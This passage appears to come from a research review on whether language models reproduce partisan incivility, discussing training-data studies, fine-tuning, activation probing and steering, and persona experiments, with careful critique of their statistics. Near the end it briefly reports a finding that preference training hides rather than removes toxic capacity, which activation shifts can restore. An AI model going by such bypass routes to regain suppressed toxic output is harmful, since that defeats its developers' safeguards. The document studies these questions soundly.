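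The overall gap was 2.5 percentage points, but it varied widely by subject. On immigration, the model flagged 36.8 per cent of right-leaning posts and 18.5 per cent of left-leaning ones. The gap was similar for abortion (34.0 against 17.5 per cent) and violent crime (65.8 against 47.8). There was almost no gap on foreign policy, and on the economy the model flagged a slightly higher share of left-leaning posts (9.4 per cent against 8.8). Democracy, by far the most common subject, had a small gap, which lowered the overall figure.

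The moderation model probably accounts for part of the immigration and crime gaps. It flags violent content as well as harassment, and Cao and colleagues warn that it may not distinguish an account of a violent event from hostility towards someone. A post that describes a murder and demands tougher sentences could be flagged without insulting anybody. If right-leaning users write more posts like this, the measured gap will overstate the difference in rudeness.

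The human baseline has to cover the same subject as the model's output. Simulated partisans should show a much larger gap on immigration than on inflation, even if the model copies people perfectly. Comparing both results with a single figure for "Republicans on X" would make the model look biased on immigration and fair on inflation.

### Other countries, and politicians

Falkenberg and colleagues started with every public tweet from one 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million, and kept those by elected politicians or connected to them in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sorted users by which politicians they retweeted, since a retweet usually signals agreement. This avoids the circularity in the X election study, because the labels did not depend on how angry users sounded.

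Mentions of the other side were more toxic than mentions of one's own side in all nine countries. The left showed this pattern in every country and the right in eight. In the United Kingdom, the right was slightly more toxic towards itself than towards the left, probably because of quarrels between Conservatives and parties further right. Neither the left nor the right was consistently more toxic towards the other side.

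The two sides may still have been unequal within individual countries, and the study covered only one day. "Left" and "right" are also rough labels. In Germany, the main division was between the governing parties and the populists, with the Left party and the far-right AfD on the same side. But the study is strong evidence against treating an American gap as a general fact about conservatives or progressives. If model developers' data contain text from many countries, there is no single human baseline for a generic "right-wing" persona.

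Politicians differ more clearly than ordinary users do. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate about 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil). The share rated 2 or 3 rose from about 2.7 per cent in 2017 to 5.8 per cent in 2021–2022. These ratings are not Perspective scores, and they miss about a third of the tweets that human coders considered severely uncivil.

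Nationalist and radical-right parties were the most uncivil throughout. Their rate rose from 10.1 per cent in 2017 to a peak of 15.8 in 2020, then fell to 12.7. Conservatives, whose rate rose from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent, were more civil than social democrats, whose rate rose from 2.6 to 5.6, at both the start and the end of the period. The radical left's rate rose from 3.4 to 8.8 per cent. A comparison of "right" with "left" would therefore give different answers depending on whether "right" meant conservatives or nationalists. The ranking also applies poorly to the United States, where each major party contains politicians who would be spread across several parties in Europe.

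Populism, the claim that a corrupt elite is betraying decent ordinary people, predicted incivility better than a party's economic position did, and so did being in opposition. A party one standard deviation more populist than another had 46 per cent higher odds of severe incivility. Governing parties had 38 per cent lower odds than opposition parties, and the effect of populism was stronger in opposition.

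The dates of a model's training text therefore matter. The Republicans did not hold the White House between 2021 and the end of 2024, so text from those years shows them in opposition, which could partly explain a small Republican excess on X in 2024. But Törnberg and Chueri studied politicians, and their design can't establish that losing office makes a party ruder, let alone its supporters. Because incivility has generally risen, a corpus heavy in recent tweets would also contain ruder tweets from nearly every kind of politician than one that stopped in 2017.

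### The people who write political text

Left–right position also explains very little about which individual Americans write toxic posts. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, tracked 43,151 American Twitter accounts through 2022 and estimated each one's position from whom it followed. Position had a correlation of 0.054 with toxicity, which explains about 0.3 per cent of the variation. The political diversity of the accounts a user mentioned had a correlation of 0.317, which explains about 10 per cent. Position also added too little to be kept in a model that allowed for curved relationships, which could have detected higher toxicity at both extremes.

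Mamakos and Finkel (2023), in *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, found that left-wing and right-wing Reddit users were almost equally toxic when they weren't discussing politics. They compared users' comments in forums with no political slant, such as those about films or programming, after removing any political comments. In the working-paper version, users who were also active in left-wing communities but not right-wing ones were 0.27 standard deviations more toxic than users active in neither. The difference was 0.25 for users active in right-wing communities but not left-wing ones, and 0.54 for users active in both, who were the most toxic group.

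The proposed explanation is that rude people are drawn to political argument. Users' toxicity in partisan forums correlated at 0.47 with their toxicity in non-partisan forums, and their comments elsewhere did not become more toxic as they took part in more partisan forums. This observational study of one site can't exclude every other explanation, but its findings make it hard to blame the toxicity on politics alone.

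Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked 9.25 million posts to the survey answers of the Americans who wrote them. People who were more interested in politics, knew more about it and took part in it more were more hostile online. The hostile users also posted more often and had more followers. Even a small number of such users can have an effect, and *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (2024) describes extremely toxic users as rare.

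The partisans in a language model's training text are therefore a skewed sample of each party. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 per cent of a party's supporters include insults in 20 per cent of their posts, the rest do so in 2 per cent, and the first group writes ten times as much per person. The average supporter's rate of insults is 3.8 per cent, but the rate across all posts is about 11.5 per cent. A model that accurately reproduced those posts would make the party's supporters seem far ruder than they are on average. If both parties have the same kind of rude and prolific minority, the model's personas for both would be more toxic, but neither would be more toxic than the other.

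## Experiments that change the training text or the model's internals

Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in training data correlate with those of most base models, but this correlation doesn't show that the text shaped the models. Researchers can test that by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. They can also change a trained model's internal values while it generates text, which shows whether its output depends on what it has learned about the parties. Most of these experiments measured sentiment or political lean, and only those that changed the pretraining data measured toxicity.

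### Completing "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, looked for hostility between groups without naming any group. They prompted 56 models with only the words "We are" or "They are" and collected 1,000 completed sentences of each kind from each model. A sentiment classifier labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers called it ingroup solidarity if the "We are" sentences were more often positive, and outgroup hostility if the "They are" sentences were more often negative.

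They reported both as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.25. For negative sentences, the odds ratio is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative divided by the odds that a "We are" sentence is, and it equals 1 if the two kinds don't differ. Across the 56 models it was 2.15. The researchers describe this as "115% more likely", but the odds are 115 per cent higher, not the probability. In a hypothetical model where 20 per cent of "We are" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 2.15 would make 35 per cent of "They are" sentences negative, which is 1.75 times the proportion.

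The odds of a sentence being positive were 1.93 times as high when it began with "We are" as when it began with "They are". All but four models showed ingroup solidarity, and all but six showed outgroup hostility. Larger models showed very slightly more hostility than smaller ones.

Hu and colleagues then took human-written sentences with the same openings from four web corpora used in pretraining: C4, the Pile, OpenWebText and a late-2022 collection called OLM. The odds ratios in these sentences were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. On solidarity, 44 of the 56 models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average, and on hostility 42 were. This is roughly what the likelihood argument predicts. However, each model's ratio depends on only 2,000 sentences, so the estimates are noisy and the test could easily miss real differences. The models' pooled hostility was also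 higher than the corpora's, partly because nine models had exceptionally high values.

A sentence can be negative without being toxic. One sentence that the classifier labelled negative was a polite apology beginning "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience". A sentence beginning "They are" may also be about faulty tyres rather than people. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much abuse they write. In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues later scored both the sentiment and the toxicity of ten Chinese models' responses to "We" and "They" prompts covering 240 social groups.

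Post-trained models showed less bias than base models, with most odds ratios below 2, but some of this difference could come from the prompt. Base models were given only the words "We are" to complete. Post-trained models tend to repeat themselves on that prompt, so Hu and colleagues put a random sentence from the web before it. A few models could handle both prompts, and adding the sentence lowered both biases in one of them and raised both in another.

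The researchers also found 25,395 sentences with the same openings in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The odds ratio for outgroup hostility was 1.57 in the models' sentences and 2.58 in the users'. Hu and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports ratios of 1.40 for ChatGPT and 2.20 for its users in WildChat, and 1.78 for the 25 models and 3.08 for their users in LMSYS. So the bias isn't confined to artificial prompts. But users ask for particular kinds of text, such as a villain's speech or a company's announcement, and it's impossible to tell from the logs how much of the bias came from these requests.

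### Fine-tuning on one party's tweets

To see what partisan text does to a model, Hu and colleagues used tweets that another team had collected for an earlier experiment, *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022). That team took about 4.7 million tweets from committed supporters of each American party. They counted people as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. They then fine-tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on each party's tweets.

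The Republican and Democratic copies of the model wrote 1,000 responses about each of 30 public figures and social groups, from openings such as "Joe Biden is the". The researchers used a classifier to score the sentiment of the responses, then checked whether the party whose model was more favourable to each person or group was also the party whose supporters had rated them more highly in a national survey. With the best type of opening, the parties matched in 97 per cent of cases. When the opening was "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next word was "liar" and the Democratic model's was "hero".

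The result is less impressive when compared with simpler methods. Guessing "Democrats" every time would score 70 per cent, and averaging the sentiment of real tweets that contained the person's surname or the group's name got 28 out of 30. The models had also trained on the tweets ten times, and 65 to 70 per cent of what they wrote from the best type of opening appeared word for word in their training data, so they reproduced each party's dislikes largely by copying.

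Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the Republican model rated the 16 public figures more negatively overall. This may reflect the mix of figures rather than a toxicity gap. Ten of the 16 were Democratic politicians, counting Bernie Sanders, and only four were Republican politicians, so the Republican model would have the lower average even if both models rated the other party's politicians equally negatively.

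Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families with only one pass through the tweets, then repeated the sentence test. The models had between 124 million and 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Odds ratio | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "We are" sentences being positive | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| "They are" sentences being negative | 1.83 | 6.50 |

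The odds that an outgroup sentence was negative rose from 1.83 times to 6.5 times the odds for an ingroup sentence. If 20 per cent of "We are" sentences were negative both before and after, the negative share of "They are" sentences would have risen from 31 to 62 per cent. The researchers say that the models became "roughly five times more hostile", but the odds ratio grew by a factor of about 3.6. The sentences changed in content as well as tone. The Republican version of the smallest GPT-2 wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the Democratic version wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters".

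Tweets differ from ordinary web text in more than their politics, so fine-tuning on them could make a model blunter whatever their topic. In their next experiment, Hu and colleagues largely dealt with this problem by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 again after removing positive sentences that contained words such as "we" and negative sentences that contained words such as "they". The remaining text was still partisan and still from Twitter. When they removed all sentences of both kinds, both biases fell to about the original GPT-2's level or below, and ingroup solidarity almost disappeared. Twitter's style alone therefore can't explain the increase.

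Removing half of the negative outgroup sentences from the fine-tuning text left the biases close to those from the full data. In a model that matched its fine-tuning text exactly, the removal would have halved the odds that an outgroup sentence is negative, and so halved the odds ratio. One likely reason for the small effect is that the filter judged sentiment from a dictionary of positive and negative words and only considered sentences with certain pronouns. It would have kept "Democrats are destroying this country", which has no "they" but still shows the model how to describe opponents.

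This experiment also comes closest to comparing the parties. Fine-tuning on the full tweets increased both biases more for the Republican data than for the Democratic data. However, the odds ratio compares how a model writes about "them" with how it writes about "us", so it doesn't measure a toxicity gap. Suppose two models both write negative "They are" sentences 60 per cent of the time, but one writes negative "We are" sentences 20 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Their odds ratios are 6 and 13.5, although they are equally negative about outsiders. A party whose supporters complain less about their own side would therefore look more hostile on this measure.

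### Why fine-tuning only approximates pretraining

Hu and colleagues chose fine-tuning because training a set of models from scratch was too expensive. Their results show that partisan text can make a model more hostile to outsiders, but probably exaggerate the effect the same text would have in an ordinary corpus. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of partisans' tweets, which would be a tiny fraction of the text in pretraining. Fine-tuning also came last, so no later training diluted its effect.

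Mixing partisan text with other text also affects when the hostility appears. Fine-tuning did not require the models to distinguish partisan contexts from others, so they wrote partisan attacks even after the prompt "They are". The removal experiment changed only the tweets, so any hostility GPT-2 had learned in pretraining remained. Removing the same kinds of sentences from a pretraining corpus might have a larger or smaller effect.

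Another limitation is the narrow range of model sizes. The effect was similar across the 12 models, which is somewhat reassuring, but the largest had only 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Partisan text without the hate speech

Partisan text can change a model's politics and how it treats different groups, even when the text contains no obvious abuse. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a model that fills in missing words) on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit forums with the same three leanings. They first removed anything that a hate-speech classifier flagged.

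The researchers then tested the models' positions with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text, but most shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text didn't push the scores to the extremes. Models trained on text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually ended up further from the centre than those trained on earlier text from the same kinds of source. These results concern ideological polarisation and don't show that the models became ruder.

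Next, the researchers trained each partisan version of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples. Overall accuracy barely changed. For hate speech against Black people, the two left-trained versions scored 89.9 and 89.8, and the two right-trained versions scored 88.8 and 88.0. For hate speech against White people, the right-trained versions scored 86.4 and 86.9, and the left-trained versions scored 86.2 and 85.1. Feng and colleagues concluded that left-trained models are better at detecting attacks on minorities and right-trained models are better at detecting attacks on dominant groups. The second conclusion is shaky because, on attacks against men, the model trained on right-leaning news did best of the four but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit did worst.

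These differences are only a point or two, but they matter for measuring toxicity. What a classifier labels as hateful can depend on the politics of its training text, even when that text contains no hate speech. Filtering toxic documents out of a corpus therefore won't make a model, or a classifier built on it, politically neutral. Feng and colleagues suggested combining detectors with different leanings. On one of their two hate-speech tests, this raised accuracy from 88.8 for the best single model to 90.2.

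### Adding toxic text to pretraining, and removing it

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided the limitations of fine-tuning by pretraining models from scratch. They used OLMo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. The training data always contained the same amount of clean text from C4, but the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, varied from 0 to 25 per cent of the total. They trained two models at each percentage and scored their outputs with Perspective.

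Before the researchers tried to make the models less toxic, those trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic text, as the likelihood argument predicts. Afterwards, the order reversed. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
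| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Direct preference optimisation is a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Steering changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, to make its output less toxic. Strong steering made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary web text. It typically gave the true next piece of text a little over half the probability it had given before. Weak steering made its predictions only slightly worse.

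Li and colleagues argue that a model with more features to represent than it has room for must store several of them in overlapping directions. If the model has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. With more examples, toxicity becomes more distinct and easier to remove. In a small artificial network, the overlap did shrink as a rare pattern became more common. In the full-sized models, classifiers that read the activations detected toxicity more accurately after training with 4chan data, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was larger in the parts of the model where detection was already most accurate. The effect on outputs is therefore better established than the explanation for it. When 4chan made up more than about 10 per cent of the training data, the steered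 models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than steered models trained only on clean data.

A corpus with more toxic text can therefore produce a less toxic chatbot. If that held separately for each party's text, a toxicity gap in the corpus could shrink or even reverse in the finished model. Li and colleagues didn't test this. They measured only general toxicity, though they could have compared the models' toxicity after conservative and liberal cues. Their 4chan posts also came from the "politically incorrect" board, which is known for far-right politics, so the experiment changed the political mix as well as the toxicity.

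*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that removing the most toxic 9 per cent of the Pile before training lowered a model's toxicity score from 44.4 to 39.9 for harmless prompts and from 88.9 to 83.3 for toxic ones. The filtering also reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text by about 1 per cent. That trade-off seems worthwhile for a base model, but Li and colleagues' results suggest keeping some toxic text if the model will go through post-training. The best amount was 10 per cent for one small model and may differ for others.

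Hu and colleagues' more targeted filter worked well on bias, but it removed negative sentences about opponents. These include abuse, but also criticism such as "They are cutting the school budget, and it will hurt poor children". Removing them all would lower hostility by removing much ordinary political criticism, and the researchers acknowledge the tension with representing people's views authentically. Their other filter may do less political harm, since it removed praise for one's own side instead.

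None of these experiments made one party's text more toxic while leaving the other's unchanged, which would directly test whether uneven toxicity in a corpus causes a toxicity gap in a model.

### Finding a partisan direction

Changing the training text shows what a model can learn from it. Examining the activations can show where the model keeps that information and whether it affects what the model writes. Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 successive layers, and at each layer it represents its current position in the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

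s = h · ω

Here h is the list of activations, ω is the list of weights and s is the score. Tam's classifier of congressional tweets was a probe of this kind. A program had chosen its weights to give Republicans high scores and Democrats low ones. The weights also define a direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and moving the activations along that direction raises the score.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam trained a probe at every layer. The probes did little better than chance in the first few layers. By layer 14 their AUC, the share of Republican–Democratic pairs that a probe ranks correctly, had passed 0.92, and it changed little after that. At layer 18 it was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets not used to train the probe. Tam chose this layer for further experiments because the partisan signal was already stable and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output.

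Other ways of finding the direction give different results. Subtracting the average activations for Democratic tweets from those for Republican tweets gave an AUC of only 0.715, which suggests that partisanship involves more than one dimension. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses differences between averages, but only at the components within each layer that best distinguish liberal from conservative text. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers learned separate directions for different dimensions of political opinion. "The partisan direction" is therefore shorthand for the direction that a particular probe finds using a particular set of texts.

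### Steering along it

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether this direction affects the output, Tam added it to or subtracted it from the activations at layer 18 while the model was writing. Tam tried this on 150 openings, with changes of 15 to 30 per cent of the activations' overall size.

Steering the model left or right reversed some of its answers. When steered left, it continued "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer and more effective system, and when steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". Other answers kept the same position but changed in style. The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people, usually people on the side it was steered toward. The "nightmare" completion, for example, named a Republican congressman. Steering also changed answers to some non-political questions, though it hardly affected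 advice about buying a car. Asked for good places to move to, the left-steered model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and the right-steered one suggested Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa.

So the direction influences what the model writes, but less consistently than Tam's phrase "systematic and predictable" implies. When steered right, the model wrote against repealing Obamacare and called expanding the Supreme Court "a power grab by Trump". Removing the direction should have made the text neutral. It did for Bernie Sanders, but the answer about Medicare for All still sounded conservative. Tam acknowledges in a later paper that steering sometimes moved the text to the opposite side from the one expected.

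Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a small number of parts, to break the activations down into 32,768 narrower features. Tam interpreted the important features by reading the 30 tweets that activated each one most strongly. One feature responded to high-conflict rhetoric, and its top tweets split almost evenly between the parties, 16 to 14. Another responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and all 30 of its top tweets leaned Republican. The model may therefore represent some hostility separately from party and some together with it, although reading 30 tweets is an informal way to interpret a feature.

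### Does post-training remove the division or cover it?

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its post-trained version on 84 openings. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model gave balanced summaries of both issues. Its scores on the partisan probe also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07 compared with 0.235 for the base model.

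Across the 84 openings, five features with recognisable political content were occasionally active in the base model but never in the post-trained one. Tam then steered both models using one feature at a time. When Tam strengthened the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally. Tam concluded that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output.

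Tam notes that steering shifted the partisan scores of the base and post-trained models by exactly the same amount, and takes this as a sign that the post-trained model's representations still respond. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so adding the same list of numbers to them changes the score by the same amount in any model. The probe also came from the post-trained model, and Tam warns that the base model's scores on it can't be read as partisan positions.

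The probe's political scores can reflect writing style. Nearly all of the post-trained model's scores were slightly on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. Tam traced most of this offset to a constant carried over from the congressional tweets. Much of the rest came from a feature for formal, numbered, heavily sourced writing, which Republicans in the collection used more often and which post-training encourages.

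*The Amplifying Mirror* gives the stronger evidence that partisan structure survives post-training, because Tam ran all of its experiments on the post-trained model. The probe separated the parties' tweets in that model, and pushing along the whole partisan direction produced one-sided text. The connection between this structure and the output therefore can't be completely cut, contrary to the claim in *The Neutral Mask*. Post-training more likely weakened the connection, so that pushing along one narrow feature no longer has much effect but pushing along the full direction does. The two papers also scaled their pushes differently, and both tested only Llama 3.1 8B.

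In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) found similar structure in eight post-trained models from four families, using only prompts. They told each model to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican and recorded its activations for 9,493 common words. They also built 33 scales from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad, and measured where each word fell on each scale.

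In Llama 3.1 8B without a persona, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative was almost unrelated to whether it leaned good or bad (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79). The liberal-to-conservative scale's relations to the other scales changed more than those of any other scale. It became aligned with "us" as well as "good", so the model's internal associations came to resemble affective polarisation, to about the same degree for both sides.

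To test whether these changes matched real partisan language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained two simple word-association models from scratch, one on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these two models corresponded fairly well to the differences between the personas, with an average correlation of 0.64 across the eight language models. Post-trained models therefore keep detailed knowledge of how each side talks, and one sentence is enough to bring it out. The researchers didn't examine base models, so they can't say how much post-training weakened that knowledge.

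Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that direct preference optimisation bypasses a model's capacity for toxic text without removing it, and that shifting the model's activations can make it produce toxic text again. Together with the partisan results, this suggests that these tendencies are hidden rather than removed, at least in the small open models whose internals researchers can examine.

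### What the internal studies leave out

Neither Tam nor Kozlowski and colleagues measured toxicity. Their work shows that a post-trained model can still produce each side's positions, vocabulary and loyalties, but not whether it writes more abuse when speaking for one side. A researcher could measure this by steering a model equally far toward each side and scoring the output, but the choice of steering features could determine the result. Tam's feature for Republicans was attack rhetoric and the one for Democrats was progressive advocacy, so the resulting text would show a toxicity gap created by the choice of features.

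Another test would be to find a toxicity direction, as Li and colleagues did, and a partisan direction in the same model, and measure the angle between them. Steering towards one party would raise the toxicity score if the toxicity direction pointed partly that way, and would leave the score unchanged if the two directions were at right angles. Kozlowski and colleagues provide some support for this approach. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along one scale, such as soft to hard, its judgements on other scales moved too. The alignment between two scales predicted how much steering along one moved judgements on the other, with correlations of 0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one.

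The same paper reports that probes for truth and morality trained without a persona gave different readings of the same controversial statements once the model was playing a liberal or a conservative. A toxicity probe might shift in the same way, so a researcher would have to check it separately under each persona, against ratings of the text the model wrote.

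## Experiments that assign a model a political persona

The persona experiment that Deshpande and colleagues ran on ChatGPT in March 2023 is still the most direct test of whether a chatbot is ruder when it speaks for one party. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old, so the results don't describe current chatbots. The design is still worth examining closely, because the difference they found between the parties is so small that whether it means anything depends on details of the method.

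### How the ChatGPT experiment worked

Deshpande and colleagues assigned ChatGPT 90 personas through the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer sets before a conversation starts. They instructed it to speak exactly like the named person and copy that person's style and word choice. Twenty personas were American politicians, half from each party, and 12 were American journalists, half conservative and half liberal. The rest included dictators, athletes, business figures, ordinary names from six countries and plain descriptions such as "a bad person".

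Each persona commented on 123 things, including countries, religions, professions, races, people's names and activities such as jumping. The researchers tried six wordings, from "Say something good about" to "Say something toxic about", but used negative ones such as "Say something bad about" for the party comparison. ChatGPT answered each request five times, and the researchers kept only the highest Perspective score of the five. In a separate test, each persona continued 2,000 phrases from *RealToxicityPrompts* once.

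| Persona | Toxicity, worst of five comments | Share of requests answered | Toxicity when continuing phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican politicians | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Democratic politicians | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Conservative journalists | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Liberal journalists | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Men | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Women | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
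| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| No persona | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The researchers described personas of Republican politicians as "slightly more hateful" than those of Democratic ones and reported that the difference was statistically significant. It was half the size of the difference between men and women, and it disappeared when the personas continued phrases. Among journalists, liberals scored slightly higher for toxicity. The wording of the request mattered much more than party. Across all personas, toxicity was 0.17 for "Say something about" and 0.28 for "Say something bad about".

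Because the score is based on the worst of five replies, a persona that is usually mild but occasionally vicious can score higher than one that is always moderately rude. The 0.02 gap could therefore come from a difference in variability rather than in typical rudeness. Refusals also affect the score, because a persona that refuses more often has fewer answers from which to take the worst. ChatGPT refused slightly more often as a Republican, which should have lowered the Republican score a little.

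The experiment also provides very little evidence about partisan hostility, because the 123 things did not include either American party or any American politician. The closest were international bodies, such as the European Union, and forms of government, such as socialism and oligarchy. One of the more toxic replies in a Democrat's voice, at 0.72, had Lyndon Johnson calling doctors "money-hungry quacks". That shows that ChatGPT could write abuse in Johnson's voice, but not how its Democrats speak of Republicans.

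### Ten names per party

Individual politicians differed far more than the parties did. Deshpande and colleagues give scores for five men from several countries: 0.13 for Nelson Mandela, 0.14 for Jawaharlal Nehru, 0.20 for Pierre Trudeau, 0.23 for Winston Churchill and 0.35 for Richard Nixon. Nixon is one of the ten Republicans. If the ten average 0.27 and count equally, the other nine average 0.26, so leaving him out would roughly halve the gap between the parties.

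Suppose that scores vary between politicians of the same party with a standard deviation of 0.06. This figure is invented, but it is lower than the 0.09 among the five men above, whom the researchers probably chose to show a wide range. With ten politicians per party, the standard error of the gap is

0.06 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.027

which is larger than the gap itself. Two groups of ten drawn from the same population would differ by 0.02 or more almost half the time. A 95 per cent interval for the true gap would run from about −0.04 to 0.08, so it would include Democrats being noticeably ruder. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.02, a researcher would need about 140 politicians from each party.

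The researchers found a significant difference using an unpaired t-test, but they didn't state what they counted as one observation. They gave each of the five men's scores a margin of error of 0.01, which can only describe variation between replies because each score belongs to a single person. The party comparison probably also treated each reply's score as an independent observation, with more than a thousand per party. Such a test can show that ChatGPT was ruder as these particular Republicans than as these particular Democrats, but it can't support a conclusion about Republicans and Democrats in general, because that depends on how much the result would change with different names.

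The researchers asked ChatGPT to name five men and five women from each party who were born after 1900 and had died. They then checked the lists, but some errors remained. Margaret Chase Smith was born in 1897, and Elizabeth Dole and Kay Bailey Hutchison were alive when the experiment took place. The list of conservative women in journalism includes Medford Stanton Evans, who was a man. More importantly, most of the personas belong to the politics of the last century. The Republicans include Reagan, Ford and Goldwater, and the Democrats include Robert Kennedy and George McGovern.

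It is also unclear which Democrats the average covers. The published list has ten, but the sample replies include five others: Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Elizabeth Warren, Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi. All five are women, and female personas scored lower overall (0.22, compared with 0.26 for men). If the Democratic average includes these five, two-thirds of its politicians are women, compared with half of the Republicans. That imbalance alone would lower the Democratic average by about 0.007, a third of the reported gap.

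The personas may not be faithful to the people named, either. One reply in Nixon's voice includes the words "He's a loser, folks. A real loser," which sounds much more like Donald Trump. A single reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that naming a Republican can lead the model to produce a generic Republican voice. If so, ten names give less independent information than ten separate people would.

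### When the model thinks badly of a person

Deshpande and colleagues tried to explain why some personas were much more toxic than others. They asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, for the probability that each persona was "good" or "bad", because ChatGPT often declined to answer. The "bad" ratings correlated with the personas' toxicity at 0.7, so they account for about half of the variation.

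The researchers concluded that the model's opinion of a person influences how toxic it is when imitating that person. Some personas support this. Attila the Hun left no writings, so ChatGPT must have built his voice from what other people have written about him. Its reply as Attila begins by calling its target a "pathetic worm" and scores 0.83. A politician with many enemies among the people who wrote the training text could likewise get a harsher voice than his own speeches would justify, as in the earlier example of a party whose label appears in hostile portrayals.

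A correlation of 0.7 could also arise without any such effect among ordinary politicians. Suppose a rater calls 20 villains bad and 70 other people good, and the villains' average toxicity is 0.45 while the others' is 0.22. If toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.09 within each group, the correlation across all 90 is about 0.7, even though the ratings are unrelated to toxicity within either group. The actual set of personas contained 15 dictators and several descriptions such as "a horrible person", which might account for much of the result. It is also possible that people who really were abusive received both bad ratings and abusive imitations, with neither causing the other.

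Deshpande and colleagues did not report the ratings by party, so their correlation can't explain the party gap. Researchers could test the effect of reputation better by inventing a senator and describing them as widely admired in one prompt and widely despised in another, with the same party and policies in both. If the model were ruder when playing the despised senator, reputation would be the cause of the difference.

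Later work on the internals of language models gives some evidence of whether they generally favour one political side. Kozlowski and colleagues, who studied eight models released after the ChatGPT experiment, also told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a helpful AI assistant and found a weak association between "liberal" and "good" (a correlation of 0.21). The associations were far stronger with the partisan personas, so a general bias against one side seems unlikely to persist when the model is playing that side. A bias against a particular politician might persist, because the prompt then names a person with a reputation.

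### Ideologies instead of famous names

Using an ideology as the persona avoids the problem of choosing politicians. In *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested 162 personas on ChatGPT and three open chatbots (Blender, Alpaca and Vicuna). Eight of the personas were ideologies, including liberalism and conservatism. Another 27 were political figures from around the world, including five American Democrats but no Republicans, so the study does not compare the parties.

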